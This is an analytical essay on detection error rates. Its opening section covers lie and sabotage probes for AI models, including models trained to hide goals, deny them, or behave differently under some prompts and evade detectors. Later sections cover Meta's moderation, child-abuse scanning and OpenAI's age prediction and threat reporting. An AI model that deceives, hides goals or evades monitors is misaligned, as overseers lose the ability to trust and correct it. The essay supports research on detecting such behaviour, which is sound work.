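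Recall has a similar problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues count every step after the agent first turns to its hidden task as sabotage, including steps that are harmless in themselves. A probe that flags half of these steps might start flagging halfway through every bad run, or it might flag every step in half of the bad runs and none in the rest.

### Was it a lie?

To count either error, researchers have to know which responses were deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers usually don't know this. Chughtai had also worked on the original probe. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. Whether a response counts as strategic deception depends on what the model believes and wants.

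Some deceptive behaviour involves no intent to deceive, as when a stick insect fools birds. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also have learned just a reflex. In that case, a detector that looks for intent should not flag the answers, but an evaluator who labels every wrong answer a lie will count each unflagged answer as a miss.

Role-play also makes replies hard to label as honest or deceptive. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it also described its own "ramrod straight" posture and steady voice. Under MASK's rules, the reply would count as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues think Gemini was probably writing fiction. When they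 asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The effect was much weaker when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. If Gemini believed the first prompt, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and flagging it as deception would be a false alarm. If Gemini didn't believe it, the reply was a lie, and a detector that didn't flag it would have missed it.

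Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by looking for statements the model believes are false, whatever its reasons for making them, but they still need to know what it believes. One of their tests used a model that another team had trained to do badly at mathematics in English and to deny it. The probe barely distinguished these denials from honest ones (AUROC 0.63). Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was probably right, because the model may not have believed it had this habit when they asked. After they added an example of the habit to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This explanation is reasonable, but anyone whose detector fails can offer a similar one, so it needs independent evidence of the model's beliefs.

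Cooney and colleagues, who had trained that model, tried to provide such evidence. They trained models to hold a secret, reason about it privately and deny it in their answers. Some models believed that the user was a woman, for example, but denied knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of them to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms. This is better evidence of belief than a false denial alone, but Cooney and colleagues point out that the method is circular. They can include a lie in the test only if they have a way to detect it, so the test leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect, and the measured recall will probably be too high.

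Ordinary labelling mistakes can also make a detector's recall look lower than it is. Cooney and colleagues checked a dataset in which a model supposedly lies to avoid helping someone build a biological weapon. A second model disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies. If none of those samples were lies, a perfect detector would appear to have only 66% recall.

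Asking a model whether it has a hidden objective doesn't settle whether it does. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no known hidden objective, answered yes when Cooney and colleagues asked. A probe also doesn't simply measure the model's opinion of itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe based on the question "Are you being deceptive?" Its developers used the opposite direction from the one that the answers "Yes" and "No" would suggest, because their results favoured it.

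### Choosing transcripts for people to read

A company with far more transcripts than its staff can read may use a detector to choose which ones to review. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A miss usually leaves the company no worse off, because without the detector the transcript would probably have gone unread anyway. A detector can therefore be useful even if its recall is low.

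At the 1% limit, the false-claims probe in *AgentDecept* flagged 18.9% of the deceptive runs and, by the calculation above, at most about 2.6% of the honest ones. If deception is rare, most of the flagged runs could still be honest, but reviewers who read them would find at least seven times as many deceptive runs as they would by reading the same number at random.

Cooney and colleagues call this use the "weak hope" for lie detectors. It requires only that the score be related to bad behaviour, so uncertainty about the model's beliefs matters much less. Published results at a 1% false-alarm rate are the most relevant here, if the rate is calculated over whole transcripts. But the limit should depend on how many transcripts the staff can read. If agents complete 100,000 runs a day, a 1% limit sends about 1,000 to reviewers. A team that can read only 100 needs to know recall at 0.1%, or it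 can rank the runs by score and read the top 100.

### Stopping an agent

If an alarm stops the agent, a false alarm interrupts honest work, and the false-alarm rate per run is the one that matters. A miss can be much worse, since the agent may leak a password or delete a database at the next step. Detecting the sabotage afterwards doesn't help much if nobody can undo it.

The published results answer neither question. Hollinsworth and colleagues limit false alarms to 1% of steps, which could mean stopping a large share of long runs. They also give equal credit for catching the first sabotage step and the tenth, although an operator mainly needs to know how often the probe raises the alarm before the damage is done. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use, but strongly recommend monitoring any potentially risky model with probes. Both positions are sensible if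 an alarm triggers a closer check by a stronger monitor, as in Claude Code's two-stage classifier, and only that monitor can stop the agent.

Some responses to an alarm would disrupt much more than one run. A developer might pause a model's deployment because a detector suggests it is scheming. Smith and colleagues argue that the developer would first need evidence that the detector works on strategic deception, especially if the model's behaviour gave no other sign of it. A low false-alarm rate on Alpaca doesn't provide that evidence, because ordinary instructions contain few of the role-plays and confused beliefs that are likely to cause false alarms.

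### Supporting a claim that a model is honest

A developer may also want to cite the fact that a detector raised no alarm as evidence that a model has no hidden goal. In this case misses are the harmful error, because each one makes a dishonest model look safe.

Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal and will lie about it. They ask, it denies having one, and the detector stays silent. With recall R and false-alarm rate F, the chance that it is lying is now

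0.2 × (1 − R) / (0.2 × (1 − R) + 0.8 × (1 − F))

If R is 96% and F is 1%, the chance falls to 1%. If R is 73.2%, the corrected figure for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, it falls only to 6.3%. Cooney and colleagues give 95% confidence as an example of what a safety argument might require, so the mistake in the threshold calculation would have been enough to change whether the result met that requirement. The false-alarm rate has little effect, since raising F from 1% to 10% with R at 73.2% raises the chance only from 6.3% to 6.9%.

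Nobody knows R for a model that has learned to lie about its goals. On Cooney and colleagues' models, which were trained to lie, the rebuilt probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest responses that pass, so guessing scores 0.5. With a score this close to guessing, auditors learn almost nothing when the detector raises no alarm.

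Part of the problem was that the threshold had been set on ordinary instructions and was in the wrong place for questions about hidden goals. The probe's AUROC on these models was 0.75, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of at least 0.65 at some threshold, but the auditors would need examples of the model's lies to find a better threshold. A judge that read the models' private reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning.

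Newer probes do better. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested theirs on seven of these models and one of their own, and report AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. Their own model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of those denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. But when the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that role. Auditors who tested the model only with that prompt would wrongly conclude that it had no hidden goal.

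### Supplying a training signal

Developers could also use a detector during training by penalising the responses it flags. False alarms would then penalise honest answers, and enough of them could teach a model to avoid honest statements that resemble lies. Missing a lie is usually worse, because the lie is rewarded and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

Suppose a model tells two kinds of lie, and a detector catches every lie of the first kind and none of the second. The first kind makes up 73% of the lies, so the detector's recall is 73%. If training eliminates the first kind, recall on the remaining lies is zero, even though neither the detector nor its false-alarm rate has changed. The developer sees alarms drop to the false-alarm rate, as they would if the model had become honest.

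*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training a model with a lie detector can make it more honest or teach it to evade the detector. The outcome depends on the detector's recall and false-alarm rate, and the point at which the model becomes more deceptive probably differs between datasets. A developer can't predict the outcome from published recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, because researchers usually measure it on models that haven't been trained against the detector. The developer would have to measure recall again on the lies that remain after training, and would have to find those lies without relying on the detector.

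## Content moderation at Meta and the scanning of messages for child abuse

On January 7, 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its moderation systems were removing too many harmless posts. It planned to make fewer of these mistakes, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this meant the company would "catch less bad stuff". But Meta did not loosen its search for child sexual abuse material. It and other technology companies still try to catch as much of that material as they can.

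### What Meta changed

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the estimate behind the decision. In December 2024, the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its response to large spam attacks. That would put precision between 80% and 90%.

Meta kept searching for illegal content and severe violations, naming terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams in its announcement. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. But for teenagers, it still looks for bullying and hides it without waiting for a report. This fits the cost rule, since the same bullying post probably does more harm when shown to a teenager than to an adult.

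Meta also switched off some systems that made too many mistakes. It raised the threshold for removal on others, in some cases requiring several layers of review, and gave some classifiers additional signals. The extra signals could reduce both wrongful removals and missed harmful content, but the other changes also let more harmful content through. Meta doesn't say how much each change contributed.

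### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals?

By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its content moderation mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the reduction as more than 75% on a weekly basis.

SMEX, a digital rights group, objected that this was mostly a by-product of looking for fewer violations. Simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a company removes 10 million posts, of which 15% are harmless, and then switches off half of its systems. If the remaining systems are no more accurate, it removes 5 million posts and its mistaken removals fall from 1.5 million to 750,000, but 4.25 million harmful posts that it used to remove now stay up.

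Precision is a better test because removing less content doesn't by itself improve it. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave Meta's first global precision figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% at the end of June 2026. Instagram's precision has therefore improved, which SMEX's explanation can't fully account for. But a higher threshold for removal also raises precision, because only the most obvious violations are removed, so the improvement may still have come with more missed violations.

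To measure precision, reviewers relabel a sample of removed content. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check an item, with a third to break ties. The reviewers apply Meta's rules, so a removal under an overly strict rule still counts as correct. *Precision* reverses the measure in its own example, stating that at 98% to 99% precision, 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items were "incorrectly identified as violating", when that is the number correctly identified.

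A single precision figure for all removals (the share that were correct) mostly reflects the most common kinds. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of content that threaten or incite violence. Suppose precision is 95% on 300 million pieces of spam and 70% on 8 million threats. Overall precision would be about 94%, even though three in ten posts removed as threats contained no threat. When Meta counts mistakes, it avoids this problem by estimating them separately for each policy and adding up the estimates.

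Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025. This sounds far better than one removal in ten because it is the same mistakes as a share of everything people posted, rather than of everything Meta removed. Since nearly all posts are harmless, this share is close to the false-alarm rate. On 100 billion posts, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million mistakes.

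Those rates can also jump without any decision by the company. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" in late 2025, but it does not give the number or the length of the period.

### What appeals reveal

Before Meta published precision figures, outsiders had to estimate its mistakes from appeals. Davy tried this in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, using a spike in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Meta had probably removed more harmless content, but Davy couldn't say how much more because some people are much more likely to appeal than others.

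Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the European Union from January to June 2025. Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and other items, received 2.25 million appeals and restored 786,034 items. About 35% of appeals succeeded, but the restored items equal only 3.3% of removals. If about one removal in ten is a mistake, as Meta's global figures later that year suggest, most mistakes are never corrected. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different places and periods.

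The success rate of appeals also varies greatly by subject. When users appealed, Facebook restored 55% of the items it had removed for nudity but only 12% of those it had removed as hateful. This could mean that its nudity filters are worse, or that people who post hateful content appeal even when they know they broke the rules.

Facebook also lets people appeal when they report a post and it decides to leave the post up. It received 1.94 million of these appeals about ordinary content and removed 190,252 items as a result. These were misses that Facebook later corrected. It corrected four times as many false alarms, but this doesn't show that it makes four times as many, because authors usually learn when their posts are removed, while people can appeal a decision to leave up a harmful post only if they have seen and reported it.

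### Counting what people saw

Meta's main published measure of misses is prevalence, the share of all views that are of content that breaks its rules. If people view posts 10,000 times and seven of those views are of bullying, the prevalence of bullying is 0.07%. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Staff label a random sample of views, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one.

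Prevalence includes harmful posts that nobody detected, posts that a reviewer wrongly left up, and posts that Facebook removed only after people had seen them. It is a sensible way to measure harm, because a threat that nobody reads does less damage than one that many people read.

Measuring prevalence also requires many labels, because at a prevalence of 0.07%, a random sample of 10,000 views contains only about seven violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how Pinterest samples risky and widely seen content more heavily, then corrects for this to keep the estimate unbiased. A language model labels the sample, and Pinterest checks its labels against a trusted set.

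After the January 2025 changes, Meta reported that the prevalence of most kinds of violation was largely unchanged. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* stressed the exceptions. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content also rose, and Meta conceded that its work to reduce mistakes was partly responsible.

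Each of Meta's reports compares one period with the one before, so longer trends are hard to see. The next table combines the figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
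| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in eighteen months, so "largely unchanged" is a poor description of this category over the whole period. The rise doesn't show that the policy tripled people's exposure to violence, because the labelling changes alone may account for much of it. The last figure is also harder to compare with the earlier ones because Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence.

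By contrast, the prevalence of nudity and sexual content on Facebook fell in 2026, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that found violations its older systems had missed. Precision on Facebook was about 91% at the end of that period, slightly above the minimum Meta had reported for late 2025. If precision on nudity also held up, better detection reduced misses without an obvious increase in false alarms.

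### Why the two figures don't subtract

The fall in mistakes can't be weighed against the rise in prevalence to work out whether the policy did more good than harm, because Meta counts mistakes in posts and prevalence in views. A rise of 0.01 percentage points in prevalence means one more harmful view in every 10,000, but Meta doesn't report how many views the wrongly removed posts would have had.

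Even if mistaken removals and views of harmful content were measured in the same unit, someone would still have to decide how bad each one is. A mistaken removal might delete a joke or a shopkeeper's only advertisement, and a user might see a crude insult or a credible threat. Prevalence gives every view of a violation within a category the same weight.

Prevalence also doesn't measure the share of harmful content that filters miss. Suppose 1% of the content people would see on one platform without filters is harmful, and its filters stop 90% of that. On another platform, which has no filters, only 0.1% is harmful. Prevalence is about 0.1% on both, although recall is 90% on the first and zero on the second. If people start posting more violence, prevalence rises even if the filters catch the same share of it as before.

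The measured prevalence of violations depends on Meta's rules too. In January 2025 the company also relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and posts that the new rules allow don't count as violations, however much they hurt the people they describe. Misinformation raises a similar problem. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it couldn't provide prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for bullying.

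### The case for and against the change

Meta argues that its systems had become too complex and that broad enforcement subjected "too many people to frustrating enforcement actions". This argument is serious because a removal may silence someone on a matter they care about, and at Meta's scale even a precise system does this to millions of people.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. This is a worst case, because Meta still acts on users' reports. But reports work badly for some kinds of harm. For example, members of a closed group who all approve of a threat have no reason to report it, and its target may never see it.

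In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, said that Meta had announced the changes hastily, outside its usual procedure, and without publishing any assessment of their effects on human rights. It also asked Meta to examine whether less automatic detection would do more harm in countries in crisis, such as those at war. Such harm could easily go unnoticed in a global average. If prevalence doubled in a country with 1% of Facebook's views, the worldwide figure would rise only from 0.070% to 0.071%.

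The published figures provide good evidence that Meta makes fewer mistakes, and weaker evidence for its critics' claim that people see more harmful content. This difference is partly due to what Meta measures. The summary measures in Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* are the volume of removals, their precision and the number of false positives, none of which counts the violating content that Meta failed to remove.

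### What the EU makes platforms publish

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. For the first few years, companies could decide for themselves what those terms meant. Jia (2023) pointed out that literal accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, and argued that the law should be read as requiring precision and recall.

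Facebook's report for the first half of 2025 shows how little a company could disclose about accuracy. Its only indicator was an "automation overturn rate" of 4.1%, the share of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram that Meta later reversed. This is a rough measure of false alarms because, as Meta acknowledges, some mistakes are never reversed and some reversals don't correct a mistake. It doesn't measure misses, so Meta could have lowered its "error rate" by removing only the most blatant violations.

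The same report breaks the rate down by language for ordinary Facebook content, and all 24 languages have rates above the overall 4.1%. They range from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The overall rate covers a different set of actions, which may include many that have no language and that few people contest, such as those against spam and fake accounts. For someone who writes in Italian, the Italian rate would be much more informative than the overall rate.

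New rules have since closed part of the gap. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* made companies collect data in a standard form from July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026. The forms require companies to report accuracy, precision and recall, so readers can separate misses from false alarms for the first time. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the results for eight large platforms.

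Facebook reported 96% precision and 52% recall for its automated systems. By those figures, the systems miss nearly half of what they should catch, although human reviewers may find some of that content. Facebook's accuracy rounded to 100%, which illustrates Jia's objection.

The three figures together also reveal what kind of data a company used. If b is the base rate in that data, P is precision and R is recall, then

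1 − accuracy = b × [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P)/P]

The last column of this table solves the equation for b.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
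| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |

TikTok appears to have far better recall than Facebook, but its figures imply that nearly all the items it checked were harmful. A program that flagged every one of those items would have been about 96% accurate, compared with TikTok's 91.8%. TikTok may have checked mostly items that its systems had already picked out, in which case the recall figure leaves out harmful posts that the systems had not picked out. YouTube's systems for user content were no more accurate than a program that flags nothing.

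Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because its errors would exceed the number its precision and recall allow. It may have averaged separate figures for different countries or systems. If other companies did the same, the shares in the table are wrong for them too. Either way, these reports aren't a sound basis for ranking platforms until companies explain which items they tested. Trujillo and colleagues also found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke the figures down by country when the rules asked for languages, and that Pinterest provided no breakdown.

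### Known images and new ones

In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 1.7 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse that passes such reports to police around the world. In the fourth quarter, they sent over 2.6 million. More than 2 million of the fourth-quarter reports concerned photos and videos of abuse, and over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult asking a child for sexual images. Meta publishes these counts without an error rate. The increase may reflect more abuse, better detection or more false alarms.

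American law requires companies to report apparent abuse material they find, but not to search for it. A company risks a penalty if it fails to report, while a false report mostly harms the person reported. A cautious company will therefore report doubtful cases.

Companies detect child abuse material in two different ways. One is matching software, which turns each image into a numerical fingerprint and compares it with those of images that people have already identified as abuse. It recognises copies even after someone has resized or slightly altered them. The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for a proposed law on child sexual abuse cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the best-known system, has a false match rate of no more than one in 50 billion.

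At that rate, there is hardly any trade-off. The main risk of a false alarm comes from the list. If someone adds a harmless image to it by mistake, the software will flag every copy. But matching misses every new image, and a new image may be the only evidence that somebody is abusing a child now.

Some classifiers can find new images because they learn what abuse material looks like. Others scan conversations for signs of grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them. Both kinds classify material that nobody has labelled before, and they make many more mistakes than matching against known images does.

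The Commission's assessment cites a classifier for new images, made by the charity Thorn, that can reach 99.9% precision while finding 80% of the abuse material in a test set. It also cites Microsoft's figure of 88% "accuracy" for detecting grooming. The Commission explained this as meaning that 12 of every 100 flagged conversations turn out to be innocent, so the figure is really precision and doesn't measure how many grooming conversations the tool misses.

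### A billion images a day

Precision of 99.9% sounds good enough for almost any purpose, but it holds only at the base rate of the test. Suppose that half of the images in the test set were abuse material. With 80% recall, the classifier's false-alarm rate would be

0.8 × 0.001/0.999 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%

Now suppose that a messaging service runs it on a billion images a day, of which one in a million, or 1,000, show abuse.

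| | Abuse images caught | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set of 2,000 images, half of them abuse | 800 | About 1 | 99.9% |
| One day of messages | 800 | About 800,000 | About 0.1% |

With the same classifier, only one flagged image in a thousand now shows abuse. To keep 99.9% precision on these messages, the classifier could flag no more than about one harmless image a day. Matching at the error rate the Commission cites would produce one false match every 50 days.

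If a reviewer needs ten seconds for each flagged image, the service would need nearly 280 reviewers working eight hours a day. When the images come from private messages, checking them is itself harmful. The classifier is most likely to wrongly flag family photos of children in the bath and intimate pictures that teenagers or adults have sent to each other, and strangers would look at hundreds of thousands of these images daily.

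The operator could raise the threshold, and might wrongly flag far fewer ordinary images than this, since most photos of food or landscapes look nothing like abuse. Measuring the actual rate of false alarms requires a trial on real messages, not a test set that is half abuse material.

### What reaches the police

Police figures measure something different, because police assess reports after the companies' own checks and under national law. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained figures from the Irish police for 2020. Of 4,192 reports passed on by the American centre, the police confirmed 852, or 20.3%, as abuse material and classed 471, or 11.2%, as false positives. The other two-thirds were in neither group. Precision was therefore about 20% if only confirmed material counts as correct, and about 89% if every report not classed as a false positive does. The council also complained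 that the police had kept information about people they had cleared.

Germany's federal police received 205,728 such reports in 2024 and judged 99,375 of them, or 48%, not relevant under German criminal law. That share isn't any classifier's error rate, because a report may describe an image that is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany, or one that broke only a company's rules. Each of these reports still gave the police somebody's private messages or photos.

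Facebook's removals suggest the same thing, though they cover the whole platform and aren't reports to the police. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 377,837 items under its policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, about three-quarters of them automatically. Users appealed 55,618 times, and Meta restored 25,689 items, or 46% of the appeals. For hateful content, the figure was 12%. The policy also covers non-sexual nudity, so many of the restored items may have been innocent pictures of children.

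Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google had mistaken a San Francisco father's medical photos of his young son for child abuse. The boy had a swollen penis, and a nurse had asked for the photos before a video appointment. The father's phone automatically copied them to his Google account. Google flagged them, shut the account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts, phone number and years of photos. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

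Matching software would not have made this mistake, because the photographs were new. A classifier could correctly recognise that they showed a child's genitals and still be wrong about whether there was a crime. As in the case of Anthropic's vaccine researchers, the photographs were harmless because of their purpose, which the image alone doesn't show. Google's human review didn't prevent the mistake, but the police, who could see the father's messages to the doctor, correctly concluded that there was no crime.

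### Scanning under EU law

EU privacy law generally protects private messages from scanning. In 2021 lawmakers passed a temporary exemption for companies that chose to scan for child abuse, and in 2024 they extended it to April 3, 2026. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan, including for new images and grooming. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning and would have made the exemption permanent.

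The temporary law required companies to publish the number and rate of their errors, which it defined as false positives, but did not require them to estimate how much abuse they missed. Lawmakers evidently saw false alarms as the danger of scanning, which is reasonable for private messages. But the case for scanning depends on how much abuse it finds that matching and users' reports would not. In a 2023 review, the Commission concluded that the available data were insufficient to decide whether the scanning was proportionate.

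The difference between matching and classification matters more here than whether to scan at all. Someone who thinks a missed image of abuse is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm can support matching, and at a ratio of a million they can support classifiers too. At one false match in 50 billion, the remaining objections to matching concern privacy and what else a government might add to the list of images to match. Much of the dispute over classifiers is about how many innocent people have their messages read by a stranger, and companies have published too little to settle it.

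## ChatGPT's decisions about teenagers and threats of violence

OpenAI estimates whether people on ChatGPT's consumer plans are under 18, and it decides which users who write about violence to report to the police. When it is unsure of someone's age, it restricts the account, accepting that it will restrict some adults in order to miss fewer teenagers. In June 2025, when it was unsure whether a user in Canada was planning violence, it closed her account but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

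### When the user's age is uncertain

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the age the user gave. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. An adult who gave a true date of birth can therefore still end up in the version for teenagers.

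That version limits graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges and material that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards. It also limits sexual, romantic or violent role play. The user can still ask questions, study and write with it.

A false alarm here means that OpenAI treats an adult as a teenager, and a miss means that it treats a teenager as an adult. OpenAI applies its restrictions for teenagers whenever it isn't confident of someone's age or has too little information. This amounts to a low threshold for treating someone as a teenager, which makes sense if sexual role play with a 14-year-old is much worse than refusing it to an adult.

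The rule for uncertain cases is more likely to affect adults with new accounts, because the model has little information about them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggests that adults who use ChatGPT late at night or ask about subjects popular with teenagers are also at risk of being misclassified. It reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers had been put in teen mode.

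Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate in either direction. OpenAI admits only that age prediction "is not perfect". Complaints show that adults are sometimes mistaken for teenagers, but not how often. If ChatGPT has 500 million adult users, every 1% of them mistaken for teenagers puts five million adults in the teen version.

OpenAI could publish rough figures for both errors. Each successful appeal by an adult confirms a false alarm, so counting those appeals would give a minimum number of false alarms. The company could estimate misses by running the model on teenagers' accounts that parents have linked to their own. Those teenagers may behave differently from ones who hide their age, but a rough estimate would be better than none.

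OpenAI has a commercial reason to limit false alarms. According to its *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, it may show advertisements to adults on its free and cheapest plans but currently shows none to teenagers. It can therefore lose revenue when it mistakes one of those adults for a teenager.

### What an appeal costs

A misclassified adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that verifies ages. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that the user is 18 or older, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting that user's age.

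An appeal makes each false alarm less harmful, which changes the best threshold. Suppose that being stuck in the teen version does an adult 100 units of harm, and that treating a teenager as an adult does 900. The cost rule then says to restrict any account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. Now suppose that verifying does only 10 units of harm, and that nine in ten misclassified adults do it. The average harm from a false alarm falls to

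0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19

and the threshold falls to about 2%. A company with a good appeal process can therefore justify restricting many more adults.

Adults who won't verify their age are worse off, because the lower threshold puts more of them in the teen version and the appeal doesn't help them. They are probably the people who most dislike showing a company their face or passport. TechRadar quotes one user who would rather cancel their subscription and delete their account than send a selfie.

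OpenAI has tried to limit the loss of privacy. It doesn't receive the selfie or the ID, and Persona deletes them within seven days. But the user still has to trust Persona with them until then, and OpenAI learns either a date of birth or an age prediction. The mention of a prediction suggests that a selfie alone leads to a second estimate of the user's age. If so, a young-looking adult could lose an appeal, and a teenager who looks older could win one. Asking everyone for an ID would reduce those errors but would also reduce privacy further.

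OpenAI promised in January that misclassified adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age, but by November it was warning that whether they could verify varied by account. Adults whose accounts had moved out of the adult version could verify at any time, while others had to check whether their settings offered the option. For an adult who can't appeal, a false alarm does the full 100 units of harm, and a 2% threshold is far too low.

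### Banned but not reported

Unlike a mistaken age estimate, a report to the police can't be reversed with a selfie. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account, and human reviewers examined it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a discussion among about a dozen employees. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

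On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack.

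Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required before it would report anyone. They were right that the attack was not imminent, since it was eight months away. Imminence is a sensible test for deciding whether to send officers to someone's house that night. It is much less suitable for deciding whether someone should look into a teenager who keeps describing shootings, because it excludes dangerous people who are not about to act.

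OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting users by the time O'Leary wrote. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases, and OpenAI could report a user even if they hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would report Van Rootselaar's account, which it had banned in June 2025. She dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI seems to have started changing its rule before the shooting, though it didn't report the account until afterwards.

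In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, OpenAI still uses the word "imminent", promising to notify the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company appears to have changed how much evidence of imminence it needs, but O'Leary didn't explain what in the June 2025 conversations would now be enough.

OpenAI also failed to detect Van Rootselaar's second account in time. The company had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it found this account only after her name became public. Better reporting criteria would not have solved this problem, because OpenAI could not apply them to an account it hadn't noticed.

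### Different thresholds for the same conversations

O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had to decide whether the June 2025 account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether it warranted a report to the police. From the same evidence, they concluded that it had broken the rules but did not warrant a report. These conclusions were consistent, because a mistaken ban and a mistaken report do very different amounts of harm.

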